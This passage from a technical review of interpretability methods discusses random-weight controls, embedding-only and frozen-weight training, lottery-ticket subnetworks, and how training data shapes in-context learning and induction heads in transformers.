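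Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They usually allowed 64 times as many latents as activations, with 32 active at a time. They compared the trained models with four altered versions:

- All the weights are noise, with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix.
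- The weights are the same kind of noise, but the trained embeddings stay.
- The weights are Pythia's own, from before training.
- The weights are the trained ones, but every time a token occurs, a fresh random vector replaces its embedding.

To score a latent, a language model wrote an explanation of it from texts that activate it, then judged from the explanation alone whether the tokens marked in other examples activate the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

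In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained network and the networks with random weights overlapped. Only the version with fresh random vectors, in which a word has no consistent code, scored near chance. The scores therefore depend on words having consistent codes, but a network with random weights meets that condition if it receives words in a consistent code.

The autoencoder also often restored the activations about equally well in the trained and randomised networks. Pythia with its starting weights resembled the trained network less than Pythia with random weights matched in size to the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights. Anyone who used only the starting weights as a control might therefore mistake an effect of weight size for a sign of learned features.

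Why would a random transformer yield interpretable latents at all? Part of the answer may be that random layers preserve sparse structure in their input. Suppose an input x is a combination of a few features out of many, x = Dz, where D holds the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active. Heap and colleagues also found signs that small random networks can make data look sparser than it was. They do not claim to know which effect matters more in transformers.

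One measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. Heap and colleagues looked at how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. In random models it stayed low, so their latents mostly responded to one token or a few. A latent that fires only on "Tuesday" is easy to explain, which may be why random networks scored so well.

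Earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, which Heap and colleagues cite, found that explanation scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones more clearly. Heap and colleagues' own results fit this, since random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, while those of larger models scored about as high as the trained ones. So explanation scores may be more trustworthy in small networks, where most circuit research began.

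They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues of transformers trained on chess games, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A rare word often corresponds to a specific concept, so a language network that merely preserves its input keeps something meaningful. But a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork (a knight's attack on two pieces at once), isn't written in any single move and doesn't have to be rare.

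### Aligning a random network with an algorithm

Probes and sparse autoencoders only describe what a network's activations contain. Interchange interventions test whether the network uses that information, by copying an internal value from one run into another. One might expect networks with random weights to fail this test.

The hypothesis is usually an algorithm with named variables. For the John and Mary task, one variable might record the order of the names. In "John and Mary … John gave it to", the order is ABAB and the answer is the second name. In "John and Mary … Mary gave it to", the order is ABBA and the answer is the first name. Copying this variable from an ABBA sentence into an ABAB sentence should change the answer from the second name to the first. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm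 predicts.

The variable need not sit in particular neurons. Researchers therefore look for an alignment map φ, an invertible function that re-expresses the network's internal state h so that the variable occupies a few chosen coordinates. The swap then has three steps:

1. Compute φ(h) for both inputs.
2. Copy the chosen coordinates from one to the other.
3. Apply the inverse of φ and let the network finish its computation.

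Researchers train φ so that the swaps come out as the algorithm predicts, and most restrict it to linear maps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction one can align any network with any algorithm for the task, under certain assumptions. The main assumption is that every input produces a different internal state, so the state identifies the input. A flexible enough map can then convert each state into whatever value the algorithm needs and, after the swap, convert the result into a state that leads the network to the required answer. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

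The theorem also assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover random networks that cannot. To study those, Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the algorithm above, making the swap in a middle layer. Flexible nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy in random models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task.

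In the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map was nearly perfect at every point in training, although the model began to succeed at the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps, by contrast, roughly followed the model's performance and came close to perfect only once training was complete.

Near-perfect alignment with a flexible map is about as probable for a random network as for a trained one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the result provides almost no evidence about learning. The same score with a linear map is much better evidence that training changed the network.

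Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. Networks may encode some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss those. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so the maps may have been solving part of the task themselves. A better safeguard may be to test whether a map works on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low.

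### When the score is at fault

Heap and colleagues argue that the scores don't capture the difference between trained and random networks. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing of value in trained networks. Anyone whose circuit scores no better than a random control could similarly argue that perhaps the network did learn the circuit and the measurement is too crude to show it.

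Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give this reply some support. They kept the language model's trained weights and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each latent's direction was random and fixed. In another, the weights that determine when each latent is active were random and fixed. In a third, the directions could move during training, but only up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, these autoencoders did nearly as well as ordinary ones.

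| Score | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding given concepts in single latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Both columns used the same language model, so what the model had learned was the same in each. If an autoencoder can score well without learning much, a high score on a random transformer does not necessarily mean that the transformer contains the same features as a trained one.

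Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Each type accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

Probes, autoencoders and alignment maps have parts that researchers fit to the network under study, and these parts can produce some of the result that researchers then credit to the network. The test for induction heads on repeated random tokens has no fitted parts, and neither does Xu's screen, which no head in Pythia 1B passed at the first checkpoint. The absence of fitted parts makes the comparison with random networks more convincing for induction heads than for most other findings.

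If researchers try ten scores and report only the one that separates the trained network from the random ones, its p-value understates the chance of a false positive. With ten independent scores tested at the 5% level, the chance that at least one separates them by luck is about 40%. Researchers should choose the score beforehand, or confirm it on networks that they did not use to choose it.

### Many circuits in one tiny network

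Circuit discovery usually fits fewer parameters than these methods do, but it still searches for a circuit. If the search can find many different circuits in the same network, it would not be surprising to find one of them in a random network.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, chose networks so small that they could try every circuit. One had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. Then they deleted each possible combination of neurons and connections in turn and ran what was left as a separate network.

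They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activations. They found about 536 such readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions supported them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

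As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of these readings differ less than the totals suggest. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of a single circuit, two of which differ only in whether the output neuron uses one of its two inputs. An intervention on that input might show which of the two is right, as it did in the two-pathway network, but the criteria that researchers commonly use did not.

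*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that Méloux and colleagues also found multiple incompatible explanations in random networks. This is possible because their measure of error compares a circuit with the network it came from, not with the right answer. A random network still computes some function, and part of the network may compute the same function.

The 85 circuits are also evidence about conditional forcing. Each circuit, with its deleted connections set to zero, is another setting of the same architecture's weights that solves the task, so a connection missing from at least one of the 85 isn't required. A hidden layer is required, because no network of this kind can compute XOR without one. The 45,543 readings don't show that networks can solve XOR in 45,543 different ways, because many of them describe the same weights.

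### Networks that cannot do the task

The random-weight control is hard to apply to language models because a transformer with random weights cannot do the John and Mary task, so it's unclear what would count as a circuit for it. Tiny logic networks can avoid this problem.

Many studies look for the smallest circuit that keeps most of the network's performance, such as the 80% that Tigges and colleagues required. This percentage is meaningless for a network with random weights, which has no performance to keep. Suppose a trained model's logit for "Mary" is on average 3.8 higher than its logit for "John". A circuit with a difference of 3.1 keeps about 82% of the performance. If the difference in a random model happens to be 0.02, a circuit with a difference of 0.03 would keep 150%, and one with a difference of −0.01 would keep −50%.

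Heap and colleagues had the same problem with a score that measures how much of a model's predictive ability survives when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations. They note that the score is meaningful only for the trained model, because a random one predicts badly with or without the replacement.

Researchers could instead measure how closely the circuit's outputs match those of the whole network, but if a random network's output barely depends on the input, a circuit with almost nothing in it will match very well. Scoring the circuit on the task itself would only confirm that random networks cannot do the task, which is already known.

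Measurements that make sense whether or not the network succeeds work better. Attention patterns are one example, because we can check where a head attends even in a random network. Comparing the circuit with random circuits in the same trained network, as Shi and colleagues did, also avoids the problem, but it can't show that training made the circuit special.

### Choosing what to randomise

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to say which control they used, because different controls answer different questions.

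| Control | What differs from the trained network | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh starting weights | All the weights | Did training raise the score? |
| Noise matched to the trained weights | The arrangement of the weights, but not their typical size | Does the score depend on more than the size of the weights? |
| Trained embeddings with random layers | All the layers between the input and output codes | Do the trained layers add to what the embeddings hold? |
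| One block reset | The weights of that block | Does the score depend on what training did to this block? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The training after that point | Did the later part of training raise the score? |

Only the controls that randomise all the weights directly test whether the architecture forces a behaviour unconditionally, because the others keep something the network learned from data. If a trained network scores no higher than one with trained embeddings and random layers, the architecture may play no part in that result, as the experiment with place names shows.

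Resetting one block may also give the later layers, which adapted to its old outputs, inputs unlike any they received in training. The score could then fall sharply because of these unusual inputs, as with zero ablation, and not because the network lost what the block had learned.

A partly trained checkpoint is the most demanding control in one respect, since it may already have many of the trained network's general properties, such as larger weights and sensible embeddings. Finding a circuit in the trained network but not in the checkpoint is therefore a more specific result than finding that it is absent from a network with random weights. But if the circuit formed before the checkpoint, both networks will have it, and the comparison will show no difference even though the circuit arose in training.

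### What beating the control excludes

Suppose a circuit scores higher in a trained network than in any of 100 networks with fresh starting weights, which gives p = 0.0099. This is good evidence that training changed something relevant to the score. It also counts strongly against the idea that the architecture forces the behaviour whatever the weights are.

A checkpoint saved before training is equivalent to one of the 100 random networks in this control. The other 99 reduce the risk of relying on an unrepresentative seed and show how much the score varies by chance, but they don't rule out a different kind of competing explanation.

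Ran-Milo's single-head network has an attention sink only after training. The trained head would have a stronger sink than all the random heads in any sample of reasonable size, so a researcher might report with great confidence that it had learned to form one. Yet by Ran-Milo's theorem, every softmax head that does the task accurately must have a sink. The theorem doesn't apply to the random heads because they don't solve the task.

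Free learning and conditional forcing predict the same result here, as they do for emergence across checkpoints. Drawing 10,000 random networks would make the p-value smaller but wouldn't help decide between the two explanations, because random weights will almost never produce a network that solves the task without the mechanism.

The control also doesn't test whether a result depends on what the training data contained. Training on almost any text would move the weights away from their starting values, enlarge some of them and give common words distinctive representations. A score that responds to these changes would be higher for the trained network than for the random one, whatever the text contained.

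A result that doesn't beat the control is harder to interpret. The architecture might produce the result by itself, the input might already contain the structure, the tool might be flexible enough to find it in any network, or there might be too few random networks to detect a difference. The outcome can also depend on what researchers measure. For Chowdhury's U-shaped spread of influence, testing only for the presence of a U would show no effect of training, but measuring its depth could show one.

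Finally, finding no circuit in a random network doesn't rule out a latent one, because the network's input and output codes are random too. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps can cause the opposite error, because they can supply a computation that the layers lack. Training only the embeddings and leaving the layers random is a fairer test.

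## Networks trained with most weights frozen at their random start

In embedding-only training, Zhong and Andreas train a network's input and output embeddings and leave the layers between them random. Most of the controls used by Heap and colleagues lack these trained embeddings. If a network trained this way solves a task, its random layers must do whatever part of the task the embeddings cannot.

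### Four tasks for random layers

The main experiments used transformers with two layers and four tasks:

- Modular addition: add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 199.
- Retrieval: read up to 30 pairs of a marker and a value, such as a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4, then one of the markers again, and give its value. If the last marker is b, the answer is 2.
- Decimal addition: add two ten-digit numbers, digit by digit.
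- Parentheses: decide whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

Retrieval is nearly the same as induction, except that the marker at the end has its own token. The network must therefore learn from the data that the two forms of b belong together.

The table shows the median accuracy over ten random starts. Width is the number of entries in the residual stream at each position.

| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
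|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Parentheses | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

The wide networks with random layers solved all four tasks. For the parentheses task, training adjusted about 90,000 numbers and left 25 million at their random values. The fully trained network did slightly worse on this task. Zhong and Andreas say this was probably because of poorly chosen training settings.

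Freezing does not explain all of the narrow networks' failures. On retrieval, picking one of the values in the sequence at random would be right about 13% of the time (the average of 1/k for k from 1 to 30). Neither width-16 network, frozen or fully trained, beat that, so width 16 was too narrow even with full training. Freezing most clearly hurt performance on modular addition, where full training at width 16 reached 97.2%.

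Success on the parentheses task is weak evidence that random attention does anything sophisticated. Zhong and Andreas also tested a transformer that replaced attention with a plain running sum over the earlier tokens. It scored 97% on parentheses but only 18% on retrieval.

They then trained fewer of the codes. When they trained only the unembedding, accuracy on retrieval fell to 18%. On modular addition, accuracy was 48% on training examples but only 0.4% on unseen examples, which is no better than guessing. When they trained only the embeddings, accuracy stayed at 100% on every task except modular addition, where it was 1.2% on unseen examples. So most of these tasks need a suitable input code, not just a trained readout, and modular addition needs suitable codes for both input and output.

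### Familiar mechanisms in random layers

In one network trained on retrieval, Zhong and Andreas found two heads with attention patterns much like those of the induction circuit, although training had not changed any weight in either head. In the first layer, each value attended to the marker before it. In the second layer, the marker at the end attended to the value that had followed that marker's first occurrence.

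The network for modular addition had arranged its number embeddings in circles, as fully trained networks do. A circle suits modular addition, which works like a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, since the hand returns to its starting point after twelve hours. If each number has an angle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and sums that pass the modulus wrap around the circle.

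These findings make it risky to use the weights of a network's heads to infer what the network has learned. A test of a head's weights alone would give the same result before and after embedding-only training, even though the head takes no part in retrieval before training and performs a step of it afterwards. Zhong and Andreas similarly warn that inspecting weight matrices without studying behaviour on natural data may reveal little about what a model has learned.

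### Subspace selection

Zhong and Andreas attribute these successes to what they call subspace selection. At width 1,024, the state at each position is a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions. The random layers compute nothing useful on most of that space, but the embeddings can be trained to keep the states within a subspace of a few dimensions where the layers happen to compute the right function, apart from how its inputs and outputs are encoded.

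Random layers work better when their inputs vary in few dimensions. Each of the roughly 4,000 neurons in one of these feed-forward layers responds to a random combination of its inputs. If the inputs vary in only four dimensions, 4,000 random responses cover the possibilities densely, and a weighted sum of them can approximate most smooth functions. The same neurons cover the possibilities very thinly when the inputs vary in 1,000 dimensions.

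Zhong and Andreas tested the account by measuring how much of the variation in the states lay along the ten most important directions. If the variation were spread evenly across all 1,024 directions, ten of them would hold about 1% of it.

| Task and network | Embeddings | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, random layers | 72.9% | 63.6% | 44.7% |
| Modular addition, fully trained | 42.0% | 21.5% | 13.8% |
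| Retrieval, random layers | 31.3% | 30.0% | 21.5% |
| Retrieval, fully trained | 35.5% | 83.5% | 47.7% |

The states occupy few dimensions, but those dimensions are spread across many neurons. In the networks with random layers, the ten most variable neurons held only about 2 to 3% of the variation on these two tasks. Looking for a small set of active neurons would therefore miss these dimensions.

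On retrieval, however, the fully trained network was much more concentrated than the one with random layers. Concentration alone therefore does not show that the embeddings selected a subspace in which the computation already existed.

Zhong and Andreas also worked out by hand how a narrow two-layer network could solve each task. Modular addition needs at most six dimensions. For retrieval, they show only that about 500 dimensions, twice the vocabulary size, are enough. The account is therefore better supported for modular addition than for retrieval, the task most relevant to induction heads.

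### What random layers cannot do

If subspace selection is the right explanation, embedding-only training should fail on tasks that need many dimensions, such as memorising arbitrary facts. Zhong and Andreas paired each of 262,144 keys with a random number from 1 to 512 and trained networks of width 128 to recall them. The fully trained network recalled 80.5% of the pairs, and the embedding-only network recalled 4.5%. The embedding-only network had about 40% as many trainable weights but recalled about an eighteenth as many pairs, so having fewer trainable weights can't fully explain the gap.

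They also trained language models on simple children's stories. At width 512, the average loss was 2.64 with random layers and 1.35 with full training. At those losses, the correct next token typically got a probability of about 7% with random layers and 26% with full training. The model with random layers wrote mostly grammatical text and kept to the topic, but its stories made little sense. A fully trained model of width 32 did about as well with less than a tenth as many trainable weights.

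In a third test, the network had to imitate another random transformer with three layers. The researchers had enlarged many of the target's random weights to make its behaviour more varied. Imitation got sharply worse as the target's width rose from 12 to 16 to 32, while fully trained networks did much better. A random network with trained codes therefore can't reproduce every computation that a much narrower network can perform.

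Embedding-only training can also work less well in deeper networks. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) repeated it on decimal addition with more layers. Accuracy fell from 100% with two layers to 24% with eight and 23% with sixteen. They attribute this to rank collapse, in which random layers make the states at different positions increasingly alike. In their language models, a measure of this similarity rose from 0.002 with two layers to 0.054 with thirty-two.

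Dong and colleagues suggest that rank collapse also explains subspace selection, since similar states necessarily occupy few dimensions. This may be part of the explanation in deep networks. But in the two-layer network for modular addition, ten directions already accounted for 73% of the variation in the embeddings before any random layer had acted on them, so this concentration must come from training the embeddings.

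### Random queries and keys

Dong and colleagues froze far fewer weights in their main experiments. In Frozen-QK, a version of the Llama design, they froze only the query and key matrices at their random values and trained the rest, including the embeddings, value matrices and feed-forward layers. In Frozen-MLP, they froze the feed-forward layers instead.

The third design, MixiT, is a different architecture. Each head mixes the positions in fixed random proportions that don't depend on the tokens, so it can't find a matching token. The other weights are trainable.

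| Task | Standard | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, up to 30 pairs | 100% | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Repeated induction | 99.99% | 99.9% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Modular addition | 100% | not reported | 100% | 100% |
| Decimal addition | 98.6% | not reported | 100% | 100% |
| Parentheses | 95.8% | not reported | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 90.6% | not reported | 90.9% | 92.6% |

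Repeated induction applies the induction rule several times in a row. In the sequence a d c a d a, the first step goes from the last a to the previous a and takes the letter after it, d. The second step goes from that d to the earlier d and takes the letter after it, c, which is the answer after two steps.

Frozen-QK solved both tasks that need induction, and Dong and colleagues found the usual two steps of the induction circuit in its attention patterns.

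How can a head find a match if its queries and keys are random? The weights that score a match are fixed, but the codes they act on are not. Suppose the state at the current position contains a vector u_A, meaning "the token here is A", and the state at an earlier position contains a tag t_B, meaning "the token before me was B". Leaving out a constant, the head's score is

score = u_A · M t_B

where M is a fixed random matrix that combines the query and key weights. Now suppose training chooses the tag t_B = Mᵀu_B. The score becomes

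score = (Mᵀu_A) · (Mᵀu_B)

If A and B are the same token, this is the squared length of a vector, which is large and positive. If they differ, it is the dot product of two nearly unrelated vectors, which is usually much smaller. It would typically be about a sixteenth as large in a head with 256 entries in each query and key, but about half as large in a head with four, where false matches would be common. A random matrix can therefore detect matches if the codes are right and the head is wide enough. Frozen-QK can learn to write the tags in the right code because its value matrices are trainable.

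MixiT scored 11% on retrieval, slightly below the 13% expected from picking one of the displayed values at random. Its high scores on the other tasks show that those tasks do not require attention that depends on the text. Finding an attention circuit for modular addition in a standard transformer therefore does not show that the task needs one.

In language modelling on educational web pages, Frozen-QK came close to the standard model, with an average loss of 3.16 compared with 3.05. MixiT's loss was 4.08. The standard model typically gave the correct token about 1.1 times as much probability as Frozen-QK and 2.8 times as much as MixiT. Memorisation depended more on the feed-forward layers. In networks of equal size, the standard model recalled all the pairs, Frozen-QK recalled 69% and Frozen-MLP recalled 19%.

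Dong and colleagues also prove that a single layer with random queries and keys can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier inputs, as long as the inputs are bounded. This is compatible with the proof by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky that one layer must be enormous to do induction on long sequences, because the new theorem sets no limit on the number of heads. The theorem also does not show that training would find suitable values for the other weights. The induction heads in the experiments are better evidence about networks of realistic size.

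Dong and colleagues add that MixiT cannot approximate induction because its attention is a linear function of its input. That argument leaves out the trained feed-forward layers, which are not linear. MixiT also solved modular addition, which is not a linear function either. Its failure at retrieval is therefore good experimental evidence about networks of this size, but it does not prove that MixiT cannot do retrieval.

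### Good networks found by deleting weights

The idea that a random network might already contain something useful predates this work on transformers. Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large random network contains small subnetworks that learn well when trained alone. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found that some subnetworks perform well even when their weights are never trained.

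Zhou and colleagues applied a mask, which keeps some of a network's weights and sets the others to zero, to an untrained network. Without a mask, the network classified about 10% of handwritten digits correctly, and a random mask did not help. They then trained a copy of the network, noted which weights ended up large, and masked all the other weights in the untrained original. Accuracy rose to nearly 40%. When they used gradient descent to choose the mask directly, accuracy reached 95.3%.

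Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They gave every weight a score, kept the 30% of weights with the highest scores in each layer, and used gradient descent to improve the scores while leaving the weights unchanged. The resulting subnetwork classified 73.3% of photographs correctly, as many as a fully trained network of similar size. The large network it came from gave random outputs when all of its random weights were kept, and reached 78.1% when fully trained.

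They explain why good subnetworks should exist with a short calculation. Let q be the probability that a given subnetwork is good enough, and S the number of subnetworks. If we treat the subnetworks as independent, the probability that none is good enough is

(1 − q)^S

Although q is tiny, S grows so fast with the width of the network that this probability approaches zero.

But the same calculation shows why choosing which weights to keep is a form of learning. Suppose we draw 20 random numbers between −1 and 1 and want a subset that adds up to 0.7. There are about a million subsets, so one of them will usually come within 0.0001 of the target. The information about 0.7 is in the choice of subset, not in the random numbers, because a different subset of the same numbers would usually come just as close to 0.6.

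A mask can hold a lot of information. The large network has about 69 million weights, and specifying which 30% to keep takes up to 0.88 bits per weight, or about 61 million bits in total. Gradient descent on labelled photographs determined that choice. Zhou and colleagues likewise argue that masking is a kind of training, because their masks tended to set to zero the weights that ordinary training was already moving towards zero.

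*What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) later reported similar subnetworks that translate between languages in a random one-layer transformer. With embeddings taken from a trained model, the subnetworks reached 98% of one trained transformer's score and 92% of another's, each on a different dataset.

*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) proves that deleting entries from the weight matrices of a wide enough random attention layer can leave a close approximation to any attention layer with the same input width. Attention scores depend only on the product of the query and key matrices. Deleting entries from two wide random matrices can bring their product close to any target, although deleting entries from a single random matrix can't produce an arbitrary matrix. The same method works for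 the value and output matrices.

The proof requires queries and keys to have more entries than the input by a logarithmic factor, but in ordinary attention heads they have far fewer entries than the input. Otsuka and colleagues extend the result only to transformers without normalisation layers, and most language models have these layers.

### Was the computation already there?

If a network learns a task when only its embeddings are trained, the random layers may already have contained the computation, and training only gave access to it. Alternatively, the trained embeddings may be the decisive part, and almost any random layers would work.

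Proofs that cover every possible target do not support the first reading, because if a random layer "contains" every behaviour, we learn nothing about a particular behaviour by finding it there. Otsuka and colleagues' theorem, for example, applies equally to an induction head and to a head that copies the wrong token.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, give a similar result for inputs. They prove that a random one-layer attention network can approximate any function of a broad class if a suitable soft prompt comes before the input. A soft prompt is a list of vectors that need not correspond to words. Each vector encodes one example x_i of the target function with its value y_i, and the network's output is close to a weighted average:

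f(x) ≈ Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i, where w_i = exp(−|x − x_i|² / 2h²)

The examples nearest to x get the most weight, and h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The random layer averages the examples, which softmax attention does anyway, and everything specific to the function comes from the prompt, so the result depends mainly on the encoding.

The trained codes in Zhong and Andreas's networks are more limited. They assign one vector to each token and one to each position, and these vectors are the same for every sequence, so the codes can't move information from one position to another. When the network retrieves the right value, its random heads must have found and moved it. The codes also can't store the sum of every pair of numbers separately, yet the network got unseen sums right.

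Training only the embeddings failed on memorisation and on imitating wider networks, so its success on retrieval is evidence about retrieval specifically, which a proof covering every function can't provide. By this test, a wide two-layer transformer has a latent ability to do retrieval at initialisation.

Even so, the codes contribute different amounts to different tasks. In modular addition, the circular embeddings already contain much of the arithmetic, and the layers only have to combine two angles. In retrieval, the embeddings determine which markers match, but the heads perform the search. So the first reading fits retrieval better than modular addition, and neither reading fits every task.

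The data still mattered, because the same kind of random layers did addition, retrieval or bracket matching, depending on the examples used to train the codes.

### Available at the start, used at the end

These experiments show what random layers can do when they stay frozen. In ordinary training those layers change too, and the network may solve the task without using the computation available at the start. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether the mechanisms they found develop gradually into those of fully trained models or whether full training proceeds differently.

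The similar attention patterns do not show whether one mechanism grew out of the other. We would see them either way if every two-layer transformer that does retrieval has to look back one position and then search for a match. The measurements of concentration suggest some difference. After the first layer, ten directions accounted for 84% of the variation in the fully trained retrieval network but only 30% in the one with random layers.

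A random network may also have several possible ways to produce a behaviour, only one of which is used after training. Musat and colleagues found it hard to predict from the starting weights which pair of layers would form the induction circuit.

A more direct test would start from two copies of the same random network and train all the weights in one but only the embeddings in the other. If, over many seeds, the same heads took on the same roles in both copies much more often than chance predicts, that would suggest that full training builds on what was available at the start. If the roles matched no more often than chance predicts, full training would probably not be using the computation found by embedding-only training.

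## Changing the training data while the architecture stays fixed

The most direct way to test whether a behaviour depends on the training data is to train the same architecture on two datasets and compare the resulting models. Any difference must then come from the data or the random starting weights, and researchers can measure the effect of the starting weights by repeating each run with several seeds.

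Suppose we train five networks on each of two datasets, and all five trained on the first score higher than all five trained on the second. If the data made no difference, this would happen once in 252 times, because there are 252 ways to choose the top five of ten networks. With only one network per dataset, the network trained on the first would score higher by chance about half the time.

### Bursty sequences and rare characters

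Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* to study why transformers learn from examples in their context when nobody designs the training to teach this. Their data came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each character handwritten by 20 people. A training sequence contained eight characters, each followed by a numeric label, and then one more character, whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training.

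In "bursty" sequences, the final character had already appeared three times among the eight earlier characters, so the network could get its label either from the sequence or from what it had learned earlier in training. A second character also appeared three times, so the network couldn't reliably find the right label by choosing the most common one. In the other sequences, the characters were random, and the network nearly always had to use what it had learned earlier in training.

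To test in-context learning, the researchers showed the trained network two characters it had never seen, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Then they showed one of the two again for the network to label. Labels memorized during training don't help with this task, and guessing between 0 and 1 is right half the time.

Networks did better on this test when more of their training sequences were bursty. With the bursty share fixed at 90%, increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 made each character rarer. As the number rose, the networks did better on the test but got worse at remembering labels. Rotating and flipping the images to make 12,800 characters strengthened both effects. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many rare characters.

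In these experiments every character was equally common overall, and no network was good at both in-context learning and memory. In a language, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank (Zipf's law), so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common. When Chan and colleagues gave their characters this distribution, a single network could both learn in context and remember the ten most common characters.

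Because the architecture was the same throughout, these results rule out the possibility that it forces in-context learning whatever the data. They also count against a form of conditional forcing, because this training task doesn't require in-context learning. A transformer could get the training sequences right by memory alone, and some networks that began by looking back came to rely more on memory as training continued on the same data. The results leave open whether a transformer that does look back could do so by more than one mechanism.

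### Networks without attention

Chan and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a summary forward. They used a simple version and an LSTM, whose gates control what the summary keeps. The data favoured in-context learning, with 1,600 characters and 90% bursty sequences, and the networks matched the transformer in depth, hidden size and number of parameters. None did better than chance at in-context learning, even after a wide search over training settings. They were also worse than the transformer at remembering labels, so a stronger tendency to memorise does not explain the failure.

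Later work suggests that in-context learning does not need attention. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, trained networks with only feed-forward layers. In one task, each sequence contained pairs of inputs and outputs related by a noisy linear rule, and the network had to apply the rule to a new input. With enough computation, the feed-forward networks came close to the best possible error, as transformers did. The simplest kind failed when the context held more than 26 examples, but a related design called an MLP-Mixer did not.

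The data had a similar effect in all these architectures. When Tong and Pehlevan trained networks on a few linear rules, the networks memorised them. As the number of rules grew, the networks switched to working out the rule from the context. Transformers switched with somewhat fewer rules than the other architectures.

These tasks use short lists of numbers instead of images, so results on them do not overturn the result for recurrent networks on Omniglot. But Tong and Pehlevan also cite an experiment by Xie and colleagues in which LSTMs learned in context on an artificial language. *Is attention required for ICL?* (2023) reports in-context learning, with varying success, in many kinds of sequence model. *Is In-Context Universality Enough?* (2025) proves that feed-forward networks with trainable activation functions can approximate the same broad class of in-context functions as transformers.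 It suggests that the transformer's advantage is an inductive bias, a difference in how it learns rather than in what it can compute.

### How much repetition an induction head needs

Chan and colleagues measured a behaviour and did not look for a circuit. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the data and checked for induction heads. They describe the repetition in a text with two numbers:

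- Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence.
- Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens after which the same token follows as before.

In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens have occurred before, so the frequency is 0.4. B follows A both times and F follows E both times. But C follows the first B and E follows the second, and nothing follows the last F. The reliability is therefore 2/4, or 0.5.

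Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the word-pair statistics of real web pages, controlling both frequency and reliability. They trained 60 transformers, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities. Each transformer had two layers with eight heads per layer. They scored each network by its best head on the attention part of the usual test with repeated random tokens.

The networks divided clearly into those with induction heads and those without. The researchers fitted a curve to the boundary:

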